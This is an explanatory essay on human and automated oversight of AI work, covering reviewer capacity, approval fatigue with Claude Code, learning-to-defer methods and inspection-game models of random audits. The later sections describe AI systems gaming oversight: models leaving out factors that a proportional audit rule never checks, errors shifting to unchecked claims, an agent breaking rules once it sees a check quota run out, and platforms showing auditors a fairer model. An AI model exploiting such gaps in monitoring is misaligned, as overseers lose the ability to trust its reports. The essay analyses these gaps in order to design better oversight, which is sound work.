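*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The developers reached it in the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

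| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, so reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of close attention to give. But a reviewer can also read carefully, find nothing wrong and approve without comment, so the figures may overstate how much scrutiny declined.

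Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the total. This is good evidence against a sudden, large increase in faults serious and obvious enough to make developers undo a change. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers were still catching errors, because a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault after the merge and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it.

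Suppose that 10% of proposed changes are faulty, reviewers stop half of those, and developers later revert 40% of the faulty changes that got through. Reverts then equal 2% of proposed changes. If reviewers then stop only a quarter of the faulty changes, 7.5% of proposed changes are faulty and get through. The revert rate would still be 2% if developers noticed and reverted only about 27% of them. Developers might well notice a smaller share, since people who approve code without studying it know less about how it should behave.

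The rate would also be stable if nothing had gone wrong. Perhaps reviewers skipped only the safest changes, or the AI reviewers caught what people no longer did. He and colleagues found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and they could not tell from the data whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They add that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain. To measure review quality directly, the company could have experts recheck a random sample of approved changes.

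Other data also suggest that the number of reviews can be a poor guide to how thorough they are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects at 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 level on these pull requests, and to 36% on those that used AI. Some of this decline may be because changes got longer or AI reviewers took over the minor comments.

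In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. AI-written code that is reviewed may take more of the reviewer's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge.

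### Approval fatigue

Coding agents also ask for permission before individual actions, such as running a command or modifying a file. These requests add up, since people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Its engineers call the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents.

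Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

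The drop resembles what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, a decline in accuracy during long or repetitive monitoring. Part of it may have occurred because testers who approved requests without reading them were more likely to reach the fiftieth request. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Fatigue cannot explain why testers missed 83% of dangerous commands early in a session. Rare errors get past fresh reviewers too, and many testers probably never read the requests closely.

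Experienced users give agents more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 past sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That strategy works only if users are watching the agent, and Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants mostly weren't watching.

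### Deciding which cases reach a person

If people can examine only some cases closely, they need a way to choose which ones to escalate. The oldest automatic method escalates the cases where the AI system is least confident. A later method, called learning to defer, improves on this by also estimating how likely the person is to be right, since escalating a case wastes time if the person would make the same mistake.

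*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds limits on how many cases each person can take. Without them, a system might send everything to the best expert. In the paper's method, DeCCaF, a classifier estimates the chance that the AI system's own decision is right, and a second model estimates the same for each expert. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work, to keep the expected loss from errors low without exceeding anyone's limit.

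The following invented example shows why this differs from escalating the least certain case.

| Case | AI error rate | Human error rate | Cost of an error | Expected saving from escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | $1,000 | $50 |
| B | 10% | 4% | $5,000 | $300 |
| C | 25% | 10% | $1,000 | $150 |

The AI system is least sure about case A, but a person would do little better. A reviewer with time for one case should choose B, and one with time for two should choose B and C. Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, and it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Real analysts may make errors that are harder to predict.

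DeCCaF treats analysts as equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead let accuracy change with the number of cases a person has handled. It first rises during a short warm-up and then declines according to the formula

accuracy = lowest + (peak − lowest) ÷ (1 + e^(*k* × (cases handled − midpoint))),

where *k* sets how steep the decline is. With one of their example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, gets close to 100% after five cases, falls to 85% after about 38 and then approaches 70%. Their method, FALCON, looks at both the current case and the person's workload so far. It can therefore give a case to a fresh reviewer that it would keep from a tired one.

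FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images, whatever share of the cases went to people. But all the people were simulated, and their fatigue followed the formula. The experiments therefore show that a system can plan around fatigue if it follows a curve of this general shape, but not what the curve looks like for real reviewers.

### A simulation of too much oversight

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applied the idea to the actions of AI agents. An automatic guard gave each of 125 actions a risk score and escalated those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes until it reached a set capacity. Each further review then lowered its chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would therefore reach the minimum after 65 reviews.

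| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when it escalated everything. More oversight made the simulated system less safe because harmless actions used up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrived. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people.

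The order of reviews also matters. Under Turan's formula, a tired reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions, while unreviewed actions always get through. An extra review can therefore do harm only by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous action. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, escalating everything would never be worse than escalating less, though the last reviews might not be worth the time.

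The simulation differs from ordinary work in two other ways. Turan chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, whereas nearly all the requests that Claude Code users see are probably harmless. A real reviewer would therefore spend far more attention on harmless requests for each dangerous one that turns up. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at the start. If real reviewers are closer to the testers, fatigue matters less than their low initial catch rate.

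A human study would have to measure how the chance of catching a dangerous action changes over a session. The researchers should place dangerous actions at random points and vary the number of requests per hour, to separate the effect of many approvals from that of long hours. They should also record how often reviewers reject safe actions, because a tired reviewer who rejects everything would look vigilant. They should test how much accuracy returns after breaks of different lengths. If each participant saw only one dangerous action, the study would need about 100 people at each of two points in the session to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5%. Planting more dangerous actions per person would require fewer people but would make such actions more common than in real work.

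### Loss of skill

Overseers' skills can decline over months, even if their fatigue passes overnight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the abilities oversight depends on, such as critical analysis and noticing abnormalities. It draws on an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that operators get less practice as a system does more of the work, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails. The paper also warns of a feedback loop, because developers may train later systems on the judgments of people whose oversight has already deteriorated.

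Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, from tasks such as essay writing, and from users' accounts of themselves. It does not establish how quickly people get worse at finding an agent's errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers offer some support. One developer found it hard to make even a small change, such as a new font size, in code that an agent had written. The difficulty may have come more from unfamiliar code than from lost skill, but either would slow down a review.

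Overseers may lose skill, which is a reason to spend some time on practice, such as doing a task without AI or forming a judgment before asking an assistant. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors they check for and spends 5% of their time on practice. They will have time for 5% fewer checks and so will catch 5% fewer errors, the same loss as if their detection rate fell from 80% to 76%. The practice is worthwhile if the rate would otherwise drop below 76%. Testing the reviewer with planted errors from time to time would show whether the rate is dropping.

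### Fewer requests

The remedy with the most direct evidence is to send people fewer approval requests. In the experiment with testers, Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so having a person approve every command as well would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

Those commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones can be harder to judge. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

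A filter could also make the remaining requests easier to judge. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the filter flags 83% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones, as Anthropic's check did in its earlier tests. If a person reviewed only the flagged actions, they would see about 48, and one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. They would need to catch only about a sixth of the dangerous actions they saw to do better than someone who reviewed all 10,000 and caught dangerous actions at the testers' average rate. The filter would miss about two dangerous actions, so somebody should still examine a random sample of what it lets through.

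### Batching and rotation

An overseer can batch requests by collecting them and reviewing them together at a set time. The overseer can then review the riskiest ones first, before getting tired, which avoids the problem in Turan's simulation. Each request still needs its own decision, because the AI reviewers that Han and colleagues tested judged one or two actions at a time better than long stretches of actions. Batching suits finished reports and code changes that can wait a few hours, but it is less suitable for permission requests, because the agent cannot continue until someone answers.

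Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention. By Turan's formula, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 who handled 100 requests would catch 56% of the dangerous ones. Two such reviewers splitting the same requests equally would catch 87%, and four would catch all of them. The benefit would be much smaller for people like Anthropic's testers, who would catch about 17% instead of 13.6% even if they were always fresh. Each new reviewer also has to learn the context, which can take longer than the review itself. Rotation therefore makes most sense where reviewers start out accurate and the items are self-contained.

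Variety may help overseers stay engaged, though the evidence covers how they felt, not how many errors they found. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students for three months. The tutors had to give feedback on only five conversations a week, yet they found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether their feedback had any effect. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface cannot resolve this uncertainty if overseers never see what their interventions change.

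### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Overseers can also save their attention for actions that are hard to reverse. Claude Code's auto mode does this in three tiers. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because developers can review and undo them later. An automated check examines everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

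Anthropic has not published a test of the tiers on their own, but the reasoning is sound as long as someone notices the errors that need undoing. A developer can restore a deleted paragraph in seconds after noticing the deletion, but a bad edit that nobody notices can do as much harm as an irreversible one. Overseers should therefore spend some of the time they save on approvals reviewing finished work. Some actions look minor but cannot be undone, such as uploading a confidential file to a public website. Overseers should take time over these before they happen. A short forced pause or a required reason for approval, which Mitchell and colleagues would call friction, takes little time overall if such requests are rare.

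## What if the system can predict where the overseer will look?

Ranking claims by expected harm works as long as the errors stay in the same claims. Errors may shift to claims the overseer doesn't check if developers train the system on the results of the checks, or if the system can predict which claims the overseer will check.

Suppose 10% of the amounts of money and 4% of the dates in a system's reports are wrong. The overseer always checks amounts and never dates, and the developer trains the system on the results. A few months later, only 1% of the amounts are wrong, but 4% of the dates still are. The overseer is now checking only the more reliable kind of claim and has no way of noticing. The system doesn't need to predict the checks for this to happen, because training corrects the errors that checks expose.

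The problem can get worse if the checks depend on what the system reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies models that report which factors influenced their answers. Under one rule, auditors check factors in proportion to the weight the model gives them, so a factor reported as having zero weight is never checked. A simulated rational agent left out factors that had mattered under this rule, but reported truthfully again once every factor had a minimum chance of being checked, regardless of its reported weight. Real language models also left out more factors under the proportional rule, though the paper treats that evidence as only directional.

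### How often to check

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, trace the field from arms control in the 1960s to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In the simplest version, a false claim gains the system *g* more than a true one if nobody detects it, and costs it *L* if the overseer does. If the overseer checks the claim with probability *p* and the check is always right, the average gain from making it false is

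(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*.

This is zero or less when *p* is at least *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*). With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, the overseer has to check one claim in ten, which in a 40-claim report is four checks, or 24 minutes. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of two false claims, the overseer would need 31 random checks. Deterrence takes fewer checks because it only has to make false claims unprofitable.

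Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state that has signed an arms control treaty, and shows how unreliable inspections change it. If a check detects a false claim with probability *d*, the overseer must check a share of at least *g* ÷ (*d* × (*g* + *L*)). False alarms raise this share further because they penalise true claims, which makes honesty less rewarding. The table is still based on *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, and on the assumption that a false alarm penalises the system as much as a real detection.

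| Detection rate | Share to check without false alarms | Share to check if 5% of checks on true claims raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| 30% | 33% | 39% |
| 10% | 100% | Deterrence is impossible |

An overseer who has read the 40-claim report has time to check six of the claims, or 15%. Choosing all six at random would be enough for deterrence if the detection rate were 80%, but not if it were 60%.

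The penalty also has to work for reports with several false claims. Suppose the system makes ten false claims and gains 1 for each that gets through. The overseer checks each claim with a probability of 10% and applies a single penalty of 9 if any are found to be false. On average, nine false claims get through, for a gain of 9. The overseer has a 65% chance of finding at least one, so the average penalty is only 5.9 and the system gains 3.1 by lying. If the overseer also rejects the whole report after finding a false claim, the other false claims gain nothing and the system loses 2.4 on average.

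Finally, the overseer should fix each claim's chance of being checked rather than the number of checks. Six checks cover 15% of a 40-claim report, but only 7.5% if padding stretches it to 80 claims.

### Checking when there is little to find

In 1997, the city treasurer of Munich complained that ticket inspectors on public transport collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus uses the case to show what happens when both sides choose freely. Passengers have no reason to dodge the fare if the chance of an inspection is at least the fare divided by the fine. Inspections cover their cost if the share of passengers without tickets is at least the cost of an inspection divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per inspection, the two sides settle where inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers have no ticket.

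Munich carried out roughly as many inspections as the formula recommends, yet they still lost money. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check anybody.

Fare dodging never disappears in this model, because inspections would not be worth their cost if everybody paid. An overseer who decides case by case whether to check has the same problem. In an earlier example, a check that cost $12 and could expose an error worth $200 was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 6%. If false claims become rarer than that, the overseer stops checking and false claims become profitable again, so their share settles at about 6%. A heavier penalty reduces how often the overseer has to check to hold the share at that level, but it does not reduce the share itself. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026)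 finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that may inspect its answers.

The solution is for the overseer to commit in advance to a rate of checking and keep to it even when the checks find nothing. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analysed an inspector who can announce the odds of an inspection beforehand. The announcement doesn't reveal which items the inspector will choose.

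Commitment is harder when the other side can count the checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to inspect. Suppose an AI agent takes five actions, the overseer can check one, and the penalty is again nine times the gain. If the agent cannot see whether the check has happened, the overseer can pick one of the five at random. Each action then has a 20% chance of being checked, twice the 10% needed for deterrence.

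If the agent can see the check, it knows that no later action will be checked. The best schedule is to check the first action with probability 1/14. If the check is still unused, the probability is 1/13 for the second action, 1/12 for the third and 1/11 for the fourth, and the fifth action is certain to be checked. The overseer saves the check for the last action 71% of the time. Even so, an agent that breaks the rules once can expect to gain 0.29*g*. Von Stengel proves that if the inspector commits to the schedule, the other side obeys the rules while inspections remain and breaks them once they run out. An overseer should therefore hide the checks until the work is finished, or decide whether to check each action by a separate random draw, so that there is no quota to run out.

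### Listening before choosing what to check

In inspection games, the inspector usually decides where to look without hearing from the other side. An overseer can read a report first and use it to decide what to check. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, analyse a speaker who knows several facts and always wants the listener to say yes. The listener wants to say yes only if the facts justify it, and can check just one of them. The only penalty for lying is that the listener may say no.

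One of their examples can be recast as an investment decision. Suppose a company is worth buying if at least two of three things are true: it is profitable, its debt is low and its sales are growing. Each has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others. An assistant knows which are true but recommends buying regardless, and the overseer can check only one of the three.

| Method | Chance of a wrong decision |
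|---|---|
| Listen to the assistant and check nothing | 50% |
| Check one fact and ignore the assistant | 25% |
| Ask the assistant to name two true facts, then check the first one named | 37.5% |
| Ask the assistant to name two true facts, then check one of them at random | 18.75% |

Listening alone is useless because the assistant recommends every company. Checking the first fact named is worse than ignoring the assistant, since an assistant with only one true fact will name it first. Choosing at random which named fact to check cuts that assistant's chance of success to 50%, and companies that deserve a yes are still always approved. The eight combinations of facts are equally likely and three of them contain exactly one true fact, so the chance of a mistake is 3/8 × 1/2, or 18.75%. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better here, and that the best rule without randomness is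 wrong 25% of the time.

Listening to the assistant also makes a second check more valuable. An overseer who ignores the assistant and checks two facts will find one true and one false half the time, and then has to guess. The chance of a wrong decision is still 25%, the same as after one check. An overseer who checks both of the facts the assistant named is never wrong.

A predictable check is sometimes better than a random one. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, there are two scores between 0 and 1, and the listener should say yes if they add up to at least 1. The best rule is predictable and requires the speaker to show one score of at least 2/3. It gives the wrong answer a sixth of the time, compared with a quarter for checking one of the two reported scores at random. A speaker who knows the test in advance still cannot pass it without a high score, which is evidence about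 the total.

Under some conditions, a single check can reveal everything. In an example from *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019), a firm can test a job candidate's maths or coding, but not both. The candidate wants the firm to believe that the total of the two skills is as high as possible. The firm asks the candidate what share of that total is maths, then gives the maths test with that probability.

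Suppose the candidate's true scores are 0.6 for maths and 0.2 for coding. An honest candidate says 75%. If the firm then tests maths and finds 0.6, it can infer 0.2 for coding, and vice versa. A candidate who says 50%, to look equally good at both, has an even chance of each test. The firm would believe the total was 1.2 after a maths test and 0.4 after a coding test. The average is 0.8, the true total, so the candidate gains nothing by lying.

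The method fails when the parts are valuable only together. Suppose the job needs both skills, so a candidate is only as good as their weaker skill. To deter candidates with only one skill from claiming both, the firm would always have to test both. A valuation that needs every step to be right has the same problem, and an overseer might do better to have two assistants find the step they disagree on.

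Carroll and Egorov's rule, like the one that led models to leave out factors, allocates checks in proportion to what is claimed. Their candidate gains by claiming more skills, but each claimed skill might be tested. When a system gains by leaving something out, the same rule makes the omission less likely to be checked. Overseers can therefore let the report guide most of their checks, but should keep some chance of checking matters it barely covers.

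### Random spot checks on an AI trader

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tried random checks on AI agents. One copy of GPT-4.1 played a trader who proposed trades, and another played a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader could attach four checkable claims about things like its intent and whether the risk was within the limit. The risk manager had a set probability of checking some or all of the claims against the truth.

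The clearest finding is that the risk manager approved over 96% of trades just within the limit when the trader attached claims, and at most about 9% when it did not. The approval rate hardly depended on how often audits took place.

Bańka and Chudziak also conclude that the threat of audits deterred lying, but their own model gives reason to doubt this. If we ignore the small cost of writing explanations, the model gives the same threshold as before, where *g* is the trader's reward for an approved trade and *L* is the penalty. They audited 30% of proposals in the following tests, so the chance of detection could not exceed 30%.

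| Reward | Penalty | Detection needed to deter lying | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

In the first two rows, the trader stood to gain by lying, yet almost no bad trades got through. The share was also below 1% in a separate test with no audits. It seems that either the trader did not exploit its opportunities or the risk manager's other rules stopped it. Audits that checked one random claim let through no more bad trades than audits that checked all four, but they never found a problem, while 26% of the four-claim audits did. The experiment is good evidence for asking systems to make specific, checkable claims, but it does not show that random checks deter an AI system from making false ones.

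### Dividing queries between two sources

An overseer can also be misled by relying too heavily on a source that the overseen party controls. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues consider a regulator testing whether an online platform treats men and women fairly. The platform provides an official interface for auditors, but it could run a fairer model there than the one its users get. The paper proves that an auditor cannot detect this through the official interface alone, however many queries they send.

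In one simulation, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. It gave women a positive result 24% as often as men, while the rule required at least 80%. Changing 32% of women's negative results to positive on the official interface was enough to make the platform look compliant.

The auditor had 750 queries to divide between two jobs. It used some on the official interface to estimate how fair the platform was. The rest were for cross-verification, which compared the official answers with what ordinary users saw. The user-facing side did not record gender, so the auditor had to guess it from first names, with 94.2% accuracy. Even an honest platform would therefore produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the auditor could suspect manipulation only if there were clearly more. The last column of the table is calculated from the rule that the margin of error shrinks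 with the square root of the number of queries.

| Queries for cross-verification | Queries for estimating fairness | Chance of detecting the manipulation | Margin of error compared with using all 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | None | Same |
| 127 | 623 | 70% | 10% wider |
| About 340 | About 410 | About 100% | 35% wider |

More cross-verification makes manipulation easier to detect but the fairness estimate less precise. That seems worthwhile here, since a precise estimate based on doctored answers is useless. An overseer who asks an assistant to rate hundreds of claims is in a similar position, and should spend part of the time checking some of the ratings against independent evidence.

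The result holds only if the platform cannot tell the auditor from an ordinary user and the auditor knows, from a source other than the platform, how many mismatches to expect from an honest platform. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that supplies this number can set it high enough to hide the manipulation. Likewise, an overseer who finds that quotations differ from their sources should not rely on the assistant's estimate of how much difference is normal.

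### Can a penalty deter an AI system?

If penalties for detected false claims make false claims earn less reward on average than true ones, training should make an AI system produce fewer false claims. The threshold *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*) still applies because it compares averages, and the system does not need to know that checks exist. But the system learns only from the false claims that the checks catch. If 2% of claims are false and the developer checks 10% of all claims, a perfect checker will catch only about 20 of the 200 false claims in every 10,000 claims.

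Once the system is in use, rejecting a report does not change the model unless developers use the result for further training. Deterrence then works only if the system takes likely consequences into account and those consequences matter to it. An overseer cannot assume this of every system. The trader in Bańka and Chudziak's experiment was given a stated reward and penalty, but its record barely changed when these were changed.

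The company behind a system does respond to consequences, such as losing a contract. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes random audits to detect AI providers that do not run their models as promised. Even if auditing a dishonest response has a 1% chance of exposing it, and the provider cheats on 10% of requests, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of detection.

Penalties can't prevent honest mistakes, such as copying an outdated figure without any sign that it is outdated. If a fixed system makes only such mistakes and gets no feedback from the checks, deterrence is no reason to check it at random. Deterrence becomes a reason when developers train on the results, or when the system shows signs of adjusting its work to the checks it expects. Glazer and Rubinstein's random check is useful between these two cases because it needs no penalty, only an assistant that argues for acceptance regardless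 of the facts.

### Do random checks waste time on safe claims?

In the 40-claim example, random checks take time away from the claims most likely to be false. After reading, 15% of the eight flagged claims are false, compared with 2.5% of the other 32. Giving each of those 32 a 10% chance of a check uses 3.2 of the six checks on average. The overseer then catches 0.5 false claims per report instead of 0.9, so 1.5 get through instead of 1.1. Random checks therefore reduce the number that get through only if they lead the system to make at least 27% fewer false claims. Even if the system does not respond to them, they help the overseer measure what the ranking misses.

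The overseer can make fewer random checks if the penalty is larger. If *L* is 99 instead of 9, a 1% chance of a check is enough, or about one random check in every three reports. Developers can set such a penalty in training, but a larger penalty also makes each false alarm more damaging.

Claims also don't all need the same chance of being checked. With *L* = 9, a claim that gains the system 0.1 if false needs a 1.1% chance, while one that gains 5 needs 36%. Avenhaus reports a similar result from arms control, where inspectors should put more effort into areas where violations are most profitable. The objection is therefore right about claims that nobody would gain by falsifying, but wrong about claims that look safe only because they have rarely been false. Those claims may have been true because the overseer might check them.

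Random checks that find no false claims may still be useful, because they may have discouraged the system from making them. Similarly, ticket inspectors collect no fines on a train where everyone has paid, whether they deterred fare dodgers or there were none to deter. A developer can test whether the checks have an effect by training two copies of a system with different rates of random checking, then checking the same number of claims from each. If the copy checked less often in training makes more false claims, the checks were reducing them.
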